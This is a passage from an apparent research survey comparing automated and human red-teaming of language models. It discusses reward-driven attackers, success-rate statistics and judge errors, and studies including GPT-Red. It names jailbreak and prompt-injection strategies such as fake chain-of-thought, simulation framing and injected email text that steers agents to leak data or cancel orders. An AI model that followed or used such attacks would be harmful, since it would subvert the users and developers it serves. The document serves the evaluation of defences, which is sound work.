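These families of attack overlap. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement learning attack also gave a language model the scores of earlier attempts, and their evolutionary search used a language model to suggest changes.

### What people still decide

Someone has to choose the harmful goals for an automated search. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) criticise most earlier work for not listing its goals in advance, so readers have to infer them from the judge and can't tell how many the attacks covered. For example, an attacker rewarded by a general safety classifier might learn only to provoke swearing, because that is enough to earn the reward, even though the classifier can also recognise other kinds of harm.

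Padmakumar and colleagues start from goals that people state in plain language, such as getting a model to write malware. A large language model then writes specific examples of each goal, ways to disguise them and a rubric for judging the replies. This automates much of the preparation. The attackers they trained also improved on goals left out of training, though people had chosen those goals too. OpenAI's testers discovered by talking to GPT-4o that it sometimes imitated its users' voices, which no search for forbidden text would have found.

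People also write the attacker's instructions. Hagendorff and colleagues gave their attacking models a list of persuasive strategies, and the models mostly used those, with little further creativity. Flattery and rapport-building appeared in about 85% of the attackers' messages, but this may reflect the instructions as much as what works on the targets.

Automated attacks repeat and extend choices that people made beforehand. The starting prompts often come from people. *DiveR-CT* (2024) notes that an earlier evolutionary method needed prompts from Anthropic's human red-teaming data to begin its search, and WildTeaming took its tactics from chat logs. People also decide what the judge will accept as a success.

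### Why searches repeat themselves

A search can succeed almost every time and still reveal only one or two weaknesses. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI attacked GPT-4 Turbo with models about the size of GPT-3.5. A model given only an example prompt wrote varied attacks, but just 1% succeeded. After plain reinforcement learning, 96% succeeded, but the attacks were nearly identical.

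The arithmetic of a common training method shows why. The attacker writes a group of prompts for one forbidden request. Each prompt i gets a reward r(i) of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Training then uses the prompt's advantage,

A(i) = (r(i) − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose 4 of 16 prompts succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the successful prompts more likely and the others less likely. If three of the four successes used a hypothetical scenario, the attacker will write more hypothetical scenarios next time, and they will probably account for an even larger share of the successes. Every failure has the same advantage, so training discourages an original prompt that narrowly failed as much as a clumsy one.

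Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tracked this process in three training runs. The attacker was a medium-sized open model, and the target was a smaller one that Tava periodically retrained to refuse attacks that had worked. To measure variety, Tava calculated the average distance d between the embeddings of different attacks on the same request, and compared the trained attacker with the untrained one:

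diversity retained = (sum of d over all requests, after training) / (sum of d over all requests, before training).

By the end, the three attackers kept 61% to 63% of their original diversity, while the success rate of their first attempts rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

The attacks may have become less diverse because the target learned to resist most tactics, leaving the attacker with only a few that worked. In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava tested this by repeating the training against a target that never changed. The attacks became similar even sooner. Halfway through, this attacker retained 50% of its diversity, compared with 89% for one facing a target that adapted. By the end, both retained slightly more than half. Diversity can therefore fall even when the target doesn't adapt, but Tava ran each condition only once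 and did not test a different reward, so the experiment doesn't establish a single cause.

The attackers also rarely used some tactics that still worked. Near the end of these two runs, at least 80% of the attacks began with the same four words, and about 60% of those succeeded. Attacks with other openings still succeeded about half the time, so a modest advantage had been enough for one pattern to dominate. The absence of a tactic from a trained attacker's attempts is therefore poor evidence that the target can resist it.

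### Rewarding variety

Beutel and colleagues tried to correct the problem by changing what the attacker was rewarded for. A language model first generated a wide range of goals, each with its own test of success. The attacker then made several attempts at the same goal and earned more for an attempt that differed from its earlier ones:

diversity reward = 1 − (similarity to the most similar earlier attempt).

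The researchers removed the part of each embedding that represented the goal, so the attacker could earn this reward only by changing its approach. They also penalised long prompts, because the attacker could otherwise make its attacks look different by adding irrelevant text. In the table of results, higher numbers mean more varied attacks.

| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity overall | Diversity of style |
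|---|---|---|---|
| Example prompt only, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| With varied goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| With varied goals and the style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The improvement is large, but "success" here meant only that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the reply. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the reply fulfilled the attacker's specific goal, the rate was zero for plain reinforcement learning, 15% with varied goals, and 3% for the attackers that made several attempts. Many of the successes were therefore flagged replies that did not meet the attacker's goal. The diversity scores could also mislead, since one rival method scored fairly well on them even though its attacks looked much alike to a human reader.

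Another difficulty, reported in *DiveR-CT*, is that rewards for differing from past attacks encourage variety at first but become less effective as training continues.

In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the embeddings of many attack prompts, using a similarity scale on which 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Prompts that made the same forbidden request with different strategies had an average similarity of about 0.65, while prompts that used the same strategy for different requests averaged about 0.35. A simple diversity score based on embeddings therefore mostly reflects how varied the requests are, and can be high even if the attacker uses one strategy throughout.

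Like Beutel and colleagues, they removed the request from the comparison. They also gave extra reward to strategies that were rare among the attacker's other attempts. Only attacks that worked well enough could earn either reward, so the attacker gained nothing from unusual failures. The attacker trained against a small Llama model, but its attacks also worked on stronger models. It succeeded on 71.0% of a standard list of harmful requests against Claude Opus 4.6, within ten attempts per request. Across three leading models, it found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful strategies as the best rival method. However, the reward for rare strategies relies on a fixed list, so attacks using strategies that aren't on the list don't earn it.

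Quality-diversity search keeps the best attack of each kind instead of the best attacks overall. *DEI* (2026), which uses the method to evolve computer programs, describes the standard form of the method, MAP-Elites. The researcher divides the possible solutions into cells and keeps only the best solution found so far in each. For the cooking assistant, each cell might combine a kind of dessert with a tactic, such as cake with role-play. A new prompt can replace only a lower-scoring prompt in the same cell, so an excellent role-play prompt can't displace a mediocre one that uses flattery.

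Rainbow Teaming, introduced in 2024, applied this idea to jailbreaks. The choice of cells limits the search. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) labels its cells by strategy and encoding, so a developer can see what kind of weakness each attack uses, but this makes the search space smaller. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts by how similar their texts are instead of using a grid. This avoids choosing the categories in advance, but prompts with similar wording do not always use similar tactics. The same limitation applies to the communities of prompts that Shen and colleagues found online.

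Researchers can also require a search to cover certain subjects. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) required the search to find weaknesses in a minimum share of six threat categories, which people had chosen. They report that without this constraint the search neglected some categories, and that without a separate diversity constraint it kept reusing the same templates. They tested only one model.

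Despite these remedies, the 2026 survey by Xu and colleagues concludes that most published attacks often reuse fixed patterns and repetitive structures. Its table seems more favourable, rating 10 of 34 methods "high" for diversity. The ten are all six methods it classes as relying mainly on a language model to write the attacks, and four of the five that spread an attack over several turns. But a high rating requires more than 100 variants for a single goal, and Tava's attackers show that many variants can share one opening and one framing.

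### Reasoning models as attackers

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, can plan an attack without special training. In 2025, Hagendorff and colleagues tested four as attackers against nine target models. In each conversation, the attacker received written instructions and one of 70 harmful goals, then had ten turns with the target and no further human help. Three models, two of which were also targets, scored the target's replies from 0 to 5, with 5 meaning detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

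The headline success rate is 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 goals, counting a goal as a success if any of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced the highest score. With the results of all four attackers combined, the rate for individual targets ranged from 2.86% (two goals) for Claude 4 Sonnet to 90% for DeepSeek-V3. The 97% figure is therefore the success rate for someone free to choose any attacker and target, not the failure rate of a typical model.

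The choice of attacker mattered almost as much. Across all targets, DeepSeek-R1 reached the highest score on 90% of the goals, while Qwen3 235B did so on only 12.86%. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target, and sometimes mixed up its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes identified what it had obtained as harmful and ended the conversation. An attacker's own safety training can therefore make a target seem more resistant to jailbreaks than it is.

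As a control, the researchers put each goal to the targets directly. No target gave the highest-scoring answer to more than 4.28% of the goals. This suggests that the conversations made a large difference, but the attackers also had many more chances to succeed. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends repeating the unchanged request as many times as the attack is allowed to try, which would show how much of the gain came from repeated attempts alone.

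Newer attackers can also write code and reuse what has worked before. *RedDarwin* (2026) gave coding agents a library of attack techniques that had evolved over earlier tests. Against three leading models, the agents found an average of 2.6 distinct working techniques per goal within ten queries. The ten queries don't include those used to build the library.

### Learning during the attack

Most trained attacker models stop learning before they are used on a new target, but *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps training the attacker during the attack. For each forbidden request, the attacker writes a group of prompts, scores the target's replies, and adjusts a small set of added weights before writing the next group. A hard request may produce only failures, so the score includes credit for partial progress. Training also focuses on the best attempts, since one success is enough.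 The added weights are reset to zero before each new request.

The researchers tested three versions of the attacker, all built on a small open model, against four targets. The attacker could write 120 prompts for each request. The main comparison was with "best of N", in which the same attacker also writes 120 prompts but never learns from them. PAIR and the tree-search method TAP were also allowed 120 prompts per request. The table gives average success rates over the three attackers.

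| Target model | One attempt | PAIR | TAP | Best of 120 | Red-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8.7% | 13.0% | 8.5% | 63.5% | 76.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.3% | 9.7% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8% | 14.0% | 24.5% | 70.2% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.3% | 18.3% | 20.7% | 47.2% | 63.7% |

On average, learning raised the success rate from 55.9% to 72.4%. The number of attempts mattered more, since going from one attempt to 120 without learning raised the average from about 9% to 55.9%. The usual success rate doesn't show how many attempts a jailbreak took because, as *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) observes, it counts a success on the first query the same as one on the last query allowed.

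The low scores for PAIR and TAP are surprising because Jiang and colleagues had found that PAIR succeeded on 78.6% of requests against GPT-4. The attacker here was a small model, which may have been unable to use a long record of failed attempts well. A method's results can evidently depend heavily on the model that runs it, and an evaluation that uses a weak attacker may make a target look safe.

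Judge errors may also have inflated the results. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as successful attacks, and its errors are independent, it has about a 70% chance of recording at least one false success in 120 attempts, even when the target never fails. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives the example of a best-of-N attack that appeared to be the strongest of those tested but ranked last once the researchers corrected for false positives.

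This problem affects both right-hand columns of the table, but Red-TTT has another. Its training score includes the confidence of a classifier that also helps decide the final result. The attacker could therefore learn which failed attacks the classifier counts as successes, whereas the attacker that never learns could find them only by chance. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends distinguishing the evaluation that guides an attack from the one that reports its result. Without a separate judge, it's unclear how much of the 16.5-point gain came from better jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues dealt with the same risk by checking all their successful attacks by hand.

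Judges can also be inaccurate. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared several judges with human labels and found that three general-purpose models recognised between 6% and 65% of the successful attacks.

### Cost, repeatability and realism

With automation, each additional attack takes very little time or effort. Tava's three original runs generated 110,592 attacks, with one graphics processor for each job. A person writing one prompt a minute would need more than 1,800 hours to match this. Song and colleagues report that attackers running on local hardware took 0.03 to 0.21 seconds to generate an attack, compared with 2.6 to 3.6 seconds for methods that repeatedly call a commercial model. A developer can repeat such a test on every new version of a model, which would be hard to do with a team of experts.

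Other researchers can often repeat the work too, since 28 of the 34 methods in Xu and colleagues' table have public code. But the same code can give different results when run again. Beutel and colleagues found large differences between training runs, and one rival method's success rate averaged 69%, with a reported spread of 42 points either way. Two of Tava's attackers started with the same settings and random seed but differed clearly in diversity by the second update.

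Some automated attacks are unlike anything a user would write. Beutel and colleagues consider gradient attacks useful for finding the limits of a model's robustness, but say that even hostile users are unlikely to write the text these attacks produce. Filters can often recognise this text because it is so improbable as language. Conversational attackers write readable messages, but a person would not always have the patience to write them. In Hagendorff and colleagues' study, attackers' messages that used technical jargon averaged 532 tokens, and the longest reached 8,001.

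Whether people would think of an attack themselves matters less if they can copy it, as many WildChat users did with prompts they had found online. A developer therefore can't dismiss an attack just because nobody would think of it, especially if it works on many requests.

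## Experiments that compare human and automated attackers

Four studies published between 2024 and 2026 had people and software attack the same targets to see which was better at breaking models. People did better in two of them and software in the other two. In each study, the winning side also had an advantage that had little to do with skill, such as more messages, more persistence or more attackers.

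### Experts who could hold a conversation

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had four defences attacked by professional testers working for the data company Scale AI. Each defence was a modified version of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, with no separate classifiers around it. RR and CYGNET alter the model's internal activity to make harmful output less likely, while LAT and DERTA train the model in different ways to resist attack. The testers tried to get answers to 240 requests from HarmBench, the standard set that Jiang and colleagues also used.

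Most of the testers had attacked at least three leading language models before the models' release. They used an ordinary chat window and had up to 30 minutes for each request. If the first tester got only a partial answer, a second started from scratch. A reviewer checked every claimed success, and if the reviewer rejected it, another tester could try. GPT-4o then checked the successes that reviewers had approved.

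The researchers also ran six automated attacks, including PAIR, AutoDAN and GCG, with their default settings. Two of the six had white-box access, which the human testers lacked. An "ensemble" score counted a request as broken if any of the six attacks broke it.

On the three defences where the researchers ran both kinds of attack, people beat this combined score by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. The researchers did not run automated attacks on the fourth defence, CYGNET, because it was closed. Their human testers succeeded on 70.4% of the requests against it, while the paper that introduced CYGNET reported no successes for automated attacks. Li and colleagues warn against comparing those two figures directly because they come from different experiments.

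The main confound (a difference between the two sides other than the one under study) is that each automated attack had to fit into a single message, while people could send as many as they liked. About 92% of people's successful attacks on the HarmBench requests took more than one message. If the same share applies to CYGNET, single-message attacks account for only about 6 of the 70.4 percentage points, which is close to the single-digit rates previously reported for defences under automated attack. People could probably have done better than 6% if limited to one message, since a tester who can hold a conversation has no reason to fit everything into the first message. Li and colleagues suggest running that experiment.

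They left out Crescendo, an automated attack that does use several messages, because its code was not yet available. Hagendorff and colleagues later tested reasoning models that had ten turns with each target, so a repeat of the experiment today could let both human and automated attackers use several messages.

The programs also ran with standard settings, while a person adapts to each defence by reading its replies. Nasr and colleagues later attacked published defences and showed how much an automated attack can gain from adapting. The Scale study therefore compares people with the automated attacks researchers commonly used in 2024, which were much weaker than the best automated attacks possible at the time.

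CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than RR did, but people broke CYGNET more often. A developer who chose between the two by their automated scores would have picked the one that was easier for people to break. CYGNET's automated scores came from another paper, so the reversal needs confirmation. But even if the comparison between human and automated attackers is unequal, the result is a good reason to be careful with rankings based on automated attacks alone.

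The study also took a lot of human time. The first testers had up to 30 minutes for each of 240 requests against each of four defences, so they alone could have spent up to 480 hours. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

A smaller experiment tested a model that had been through unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. The testers tried to recover answers to 43 questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They had no technical background in biosecurity, and 30 minutes per question was too little. The researchers removed the time limit and stopped after 240 hours in total. The testers then recovered answers to 11 more questions than the six programs combined, a lead of 25.6 percentage points. Their success rate was still lower than against any of the four other defences, possibly because skill at persuading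 a model can't replace knowledge of the subject.

### People who type and people who write scripts

Mulla, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, used much more data and reached the opposite result. They work for Dreadnode, a security company that runs Crucible, a free website where anyone can practise attacking AI systems. Users try to solve puzzles, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a secret or its own instructions, or to misuse a database it can access. The data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users at 30 of these puzzles between February 2024 and March 2025.

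The main comparison uses the share of user-puzzle pairs in which the user ever solved the puzzle, which was 69.5% for automated approaches and 47.6% for manual ones. Only about 2% of individual attempts succeeded, but a pair counts as a success however many attempts the user needed.

The "automated" attacks were run by people who wrote programs to send some or all of their messages, often many variations on one idea. Crucible supplied sample code to help them start. The study therefore compares these users with people who typed every message.

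Few users used automation, though the exact share is unclear. Mulla and colleagues give 5.2% as the share of users in one place and the share of attacks in another. The figure seems to be the share of pairs, each made up of a user and a puzzle they tried. The 1,674 users tried an average of 3.96 puzzles each, which gives about 6,630 pairs, and automation played a part in 347 of them, or 5.2%.

The main confound is that users chose whether to automate. Those who wrote scripts to attack the chatbot probably knew more about such systems than the average user and were probably more motivated to solve the puzzle. They might have done better than average even if they had typed every message. Randomly assigning users to type or to write scripts would separate the effect of automation from the effects of knowledge and motivation. An easier check would be to compare the same person's results on puzzles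 where they did and did not automate.

The way the researchers identified automation adds to the problem, because it makes it difficult to separate the benefit of a script from the benefit of persistence. They divided the data into sessions, each a run of attempts by one user on one puzzle with no gap longer than five minutes. They classed sessions with more than 1,000 attempts, or more than 40 within a minute, as automated, and sessions with ten or fewer attempts as manual. A trained classifier and two language models helped sort the rest. Someone who sent three messages and lost interest therefore counted as a manual failure, while the automated group consisted mostly of people who had kept going. The manual group also got credit for puzzles that people solved within a few messages, so the rule did not only count against that group.

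The language models labelled many of the sessions they examined differently. Claude 3.7 labelled 580 sessions as automated and GPT-4o labelled 881. The researchers acknowledge that they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated.

Automated approaches did better on most of the individual puzzles, so their overall advantage can't be due only to script-writers choosing easier ones. The overall automated figure would also be higher without the 187 pairs in which the user worked both by hand and with a script. These succeeded less often (63.1%) than the 160 purely automated pairs (76.9%), perhaps because people tried a second method only after the first had failed, which would leave more of the hard cases in the mixed group.

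Manual attackers solved some puzzles that required creative reasoning up to about five times as quickly as automated ones. Writing a program is probably a waste of time when one clever sentence can solve the puzzle. But the study doesn't show that people are five times faster in general. Its times include only the puzzles that people solved, and they include breaks. They also start from the user's first attempt, so they leave out any time spent writing a script beforehand.

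### A crowd, its best member and a search program

Nasr and colleagues made a closer comparison as part of their attack on 12 published defences, by having people and a search program attack the same 29 scenarios. Each scenario put an AI agent in a simulated workplace, where it might read messages or look up a calendar entry. The attacker wrote text for the agent to come across as it worked, and tried to make it do something its user hadn't asked for, such as email a stranger. This is prompt injection, since the agent's user is the victim.

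The automated attacker could make up to 800 queries per scenario. One language model rewrote earlier attempts, and another scored the results from 1 to 10. The human attackers came from an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded to their text.

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
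| All human participants together | 100% |
| The best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| The search program | 69% |

Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios, and the program beat the other two.

Unlike the individual figure, the group figure counts a scenario as broken if anyone broke it. It can be high even if almost everyone fails, because small chances add up across people just as they do across repeated attempts. If 150 people each had an independent 3% chance of breaking a scenario, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of them did. Some of the contest's targets fit this pattern. When Gemini 2.5 Pro used reasoning and a defence called MELON, only 0.4% of submissions succeeded, but the participants together defeated every challenge.

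The group figure matters most to a company about to release a model to millions of people, because one person who succeeds can publish the method. To decide whether to hire a tester or run a program, a company needs the individual figure, and by that measure people and software were about equal. Each scenario counts for about 3.4 percentage points, so the best participant beat the program by about two scenarios, and choosing the best of three people favours whoever was lucky.

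Treating the crowd as one attacker also overstates its efficiency. Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken within a given number of queries if any participant had broken it within that number. Each participant had a separate allowance, so 100 people with 50 queries each could send 5,000 in total, over six times the program's limit.

The program, by contrast, had only one run at each scenario. If every scenario had been equally difficult and each run had an independent 69% chance of success, three runs would raise the success rate to about 97%. If the program could never have broken the nine scenarios on which it failed, more runs would add nothing. The researchers expect a substantial gain, because results varied a lot from run to run. More queries within one run would probably help less, since progress usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries.

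Other conditions were unequal too. The contest gave more points for shorter attacks and paid $200 for the shortest successful one on each challenge, so participants spent effort trimming attacks that already worked. They didn't know whether a defence was in place. When the defence was a detector, the program received the detector's confidence score, which showed how close an attack was to evading detection. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others, while the program had the same limit on each.

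The crowd's 100% success rate is strong evidence about what a defence can withstand. The program failed on nearly a third of the scenarios that somebody broke, so a developer who had tested with this program alone would have judged those scenarios safer than they were.

### How GPT-Red learned to attack

The largest reported advantage for automated attackers comes from *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's July announcement of a model it trained to attack other models. The model's main task is prompt injection. The technical paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), describes the training method, called self-play, in which the attacker and the models it attacks learn at the same time, so each keeps facing a stronger opponent.

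Suppose the defending model's task is to summarise a user's inbox. The training system chooses a goal for GPT-Red, such as getting the defender to send simulated private data to an outside address, and the one place where GPT-Red may write, such as the body of an email. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the result. Often it also receives the probabilities that the defender assigned to each token, which may show that a failed draft came close to succeeding.

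GPT-Red then submits one final version. Automatic checks reject it if it breaks the rules, for instance by changing something a real attacker could not reach, and a rejected attack gets no reward. Otherwise, the defender encounters the attack during its task. GPT-Red gets a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender gets one if it resists and still completes the summary. If the defender were rewarded only for resisting, it could learn to ignore the inbox. Reinforcement learning then updates both models, and the process repeats with new tasks.

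An attack becomes less useful as defenders learn to resist it, which pushes GPT-Red to try others. But in early experiments with a single defender, the attacker still often settled on a narrow range of strategies, as Tava's attackers did. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders with different strengths. When they trained an early version against nine fixed defenders, attacks that beat one often failed against others, which suggests that it had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

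GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

### What 84% against 13% means

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by making an internal copy of a public competition and having GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in the competition's scenarios. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios and humans on 13%.

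The human attacks come from a competition that Gray Swan AI held in late 2025, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). This competition is separate from the 1.8-million-attempt contest that Gray Swan ran earlier that year. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models across 41 scenarios, for a share of $40,000 in prizes. The models acted as agents that used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In 32 of the scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply to the user showed no sign of it. In the other nine, success depended on only the action or only the reply.

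The two sides worked under quite different conditions.

| | People in the competition | GPT-Red in OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 464 volunteers of varied skill | One model trained to attack |
| Target | 13 models with hidden names, GPT-5.1 among them | GPT-5.1 |
| Practice beforehand | Whatever each person brought | Extensive training against OpenAI's own models, up to GPT-5.5 |
| Choice of scenario | Free, so effort was uneven | Set by OpenAI |
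| Organiser | Gray Swan, with several developers and government institutes | OpenAI |

GPT-Red was already familiar with this kind of target, though not with these scenarios. The organisers added GPT-5.1 only for the second of the two main rounds, so people had less opportunity to attack it than any other model in the competition, and it received the fewest attempts.

The human figure of 13% is hard to interpret. If it were the share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded, it would conflict with the competition's results. Dziemian and colleagues report that this share was lowest for Claude Opus 4.5, at 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), so it must have been at least 35% for GPT-5.1. The 13% also can't be the success rate per attempt, which was no higher than 8.5% for any model.

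Wallace and colleagues call their measure an *average* attack success rate, which suggests that 13% of individual attacks written by people worked on GPT-5.1. In the competition, participants could try out an attack before submitting it for judging, and 8,648 of the 67,634 submitted attacks (12.8%) succeeded. The similarity to OpenAI's 13% may be a coincidence, because the competition's figure covers all 13 models.

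If this reading is right, OpenAI compared a typical human attack with the end result of GPT-Red's search. Nasr and colleagues' main comparison did the reverse, crediting the whole crowd with a success if any one member succeeded. Scoring the people who attacked GPT-5.1 as a group would raise their score to at least 35%, but the exact figure is unknown, as is how much it would narrow the gap with GPT-Red's 84%.

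Some of the human attacks may also have been written for other models. Wallace and colleagues say they took the competition's dataset, removed the human attacks and had their models write new ones. That dataset contains attacks that had worked on at least one of the 13 models, and many of these fail on others. None of the attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while attacks that had beaten Opus worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. If most of the human attacks were aimed at weaker models, their average success rate would understate what people can do when they concentrate on GPT-5.1.

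OpenAI's own tests also show that much of GPT-Red's advantage comes from being able to try drafts on the target, GPT-5.1, rather than from its special training. GPT-5.5, which had no such training, did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could test and revise its drafts. GPT-Red did better still, so training also explains part of the gap between 13% and 84%.

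A separate experiment helps isolate the effect of GPT-Red's training. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 the same tools and ten new tasks that involved making a coding agent leak data. The two progressed at a similar rate on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept progressing. In another test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that managed a working vending machine in OpenAI's office. It first practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order. Neither test included human attackers.

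This account comes entirely from OpenAI, which built both the attacker and the target and ran the comparison. Nobody else can repeat the work, because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company. The paper is more cautious than the announcement, and states in a footnote that the result does not mean GPT-Red is universally better than people, who may find kinds of attack or situations that GPT-Red has not covered.

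An independent test would be fairly easy to arrange. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers another company's model, lists five more rounds of the same competition between early 2026 and August. If OpenAI entered GPT-Red in a future round, with the same hidden model names, time limit and judges as everyone else, the result would be much easier to interpret. The evidence so far supports the claim that a trained attacker with access to its target can far outperform the average human-written attack, but it doesn't establish that GPT-Red would beat a motivated crowd or even its best member.

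### How far results on prompt injection apply to jailbreaks

Both of the more recent comparisons concern prompt injection. To resist it, an agent has to distinguish its user's instructions from those in a web page or an email. The injected instruction may ask for something ordinary, such as sending an email, which is harmful only because the user did not want it sent. In a typical jailbreak, the request comes from the user, and the model should refuse it because of its content. A program that is good at disguising the source of an instruction may therefore be no better than average at getting a model to explain something dangerous.

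GPT-Red received some training on jailbreaks, including conversations in which it led the target step by step towards a forbidden request. But Wallace and colleagues say it has had less training on jailbreaks and on attacks over several messages, and they plan to do more. The 84% therefore doesn't measure how often it would succeed at jailbreaking.

The boundary is less clear for what OpenAI calls direct prompt injection, in which the user's message tries to override the developer's instructions, for example to make the model reveal a secret number. Like getting dessert recipes from the cooking assistant, this counts as a jailbreak in the broad sense, as do many of the Crucible puzzles. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model trained on GPT-Red's attacks, fails against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. It doesn't give a success rate for human attackers on the same test.

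Of the four studies, only the Scale study compared people and software entirely on requests for harmful content, so it is the most relevant to jailbreaks. However, it is also the oldest, its targets were versions of a small model, and its programs could send only one message. Developments in software have therefore made its comparison the most outdated of the four.

### Whether software finds new kinds of attack

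A program can succeed more often than human attackers without finding a new strategy. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues looked at the attacks their search program had tried, which included encodings, other languages, unusual formats and text disguised as system messages. They noticed no strategy that was completely absent from the research literature and the internet. They describe this as an impression "at a glance", not the result of a systematic comparison.

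OpenAI makes a stronger claim for its own software, saying that an early version of GPT-Red discovered a "novel class" of attack, which it calls fake chain-of-thought. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The attacker's text imitates this reasoning, and the target treats it as a conclusion it has already reached. According to OpenAI, such attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. In an earlier post about its browser agent, Atlas, OpenAI also credited internal automated red-teaming with uncovering a new class of prompt injection.

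The competition that OpenAI used for its comparison casts doubt on the claim about fake chain-of-thought. Dziemian and colleagues had language models label the strategies in participants' attacks, then reduced the labels to a list of 27 strategies. One of these, "Fake Chain of Thought", covers attacks that insert false reasoning steps. Participants used it in 13,878 attacks, and it had the highest success rate on the list, at 4.3%. People were therefore already using the general idea widely in late 2025. OpenAI says it trained the forerunners of GPT-Red over the six months before July 2026, which suggests that its software found the idea after people did.

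Wallace and colleagues make a narrower claim than the announcement does. They say that the attack was "independently novel" when GPT-Red found it, and that another research team discovered it at about the same time. This could be true even if hundreds of contestants had used something similar. It would mean that GPT-Red found the attack without anyone at OpenAI showing it how, which is impressive but doesn't establish that the attack was previously unknown. Whether GPT-Red found it independently is also difficult to verify, because GPT-Red started as a language model trained on huge amounts of text, probably including discussions of earlier attacks.

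GPT-Red may have greatly improved the strategy of imitating a model's reasoning. The competition switched off the reasoning step in most models, including GPT-5.1, so participants were mostly imitating reasoning that their targets weren't producing. Dziemian and colleagues say it's unclear whether the strategy would work on models that do reason. GPT-Red imitates the target's reasoning closely enough that, in an example from the GPT-Red paper, the target refers to the false reasoning as its own. The gap between 4.3% and 95% can't measure the improvement, because the two figures come from different tests. Still, a developer would want to know about a much stronger version of a familiar attack, whether or not it counts as a new class.

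Whether an attack counts as new also depends on how finely researchers divide attacks, as it did for the tactics that Jiang and colleagues found in chat logs. Nearly every attack is new if judged by its exact wording, but fake chain-of-thought was already known if attacks are grouped into Dziemian and colleagues' 27 strategies. Researchers could settle this by fixing a list of known strategies before a search begins, then having people who don't know where each attack came from decide whether it fits the list.

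The same standard should apply to human attacks, most of which wouldn't meet it either. The most widely applicable attack in the competition told the agent that it was inside a simulation. With small changes in wording, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The framing is related to the role-play that people have used since the first months of ChatGPT. One participant contributed all 63 successful versions, and three others were each the only source of another widely applicable attack. A large crowd may therefore be valuable mainly because it is more likely to include a few such people.

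### No comparison includes ordinary users

None of the four studies includes people who were using a model for everyday purposes. Scale hired professionals, the users of Crucible came to practise attacks, and the participants in the two contests came to win prizes. These studies can show how skilled or motivated people compare with software, but not which weaknesses ordinary users run into that those people or the software would miss.

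WildTeaming comes closest to comparing users with an automated attack. Jiang and colleagues took tactics from real chats and compared them with PAIR, an automated method, on the same requests. But a language model combined the tactics and wrote the attacks, so the experiment compared two programs, one of which used users' tactics.

Adding ordinary users to such an experiment is harder than adding another team. People who are given a forbidden request and asked to obtain an answer become recruited attackers, like the novices whom Yu and colleagues asked for a fake news story. A researcher could instead collect requests that users had tried to get past a model's safeguards, then give them to experts and software to try on the same model. This would show whether experts and software find the same ways past the safeguards that users did, but it would need recent logs from a commercial service,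 which outside researchers rarely have.

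## When results from different methods can be compared

Unless an experiment includes ordinary users, comparing them with experts and software requires combining figures from separate studies. If one team reports that its software succeeded 65% of the time and another reports that its testers succeeded 40% of the time, those figures alone don't show that the software is the better attacker.

### What a success rate estimates

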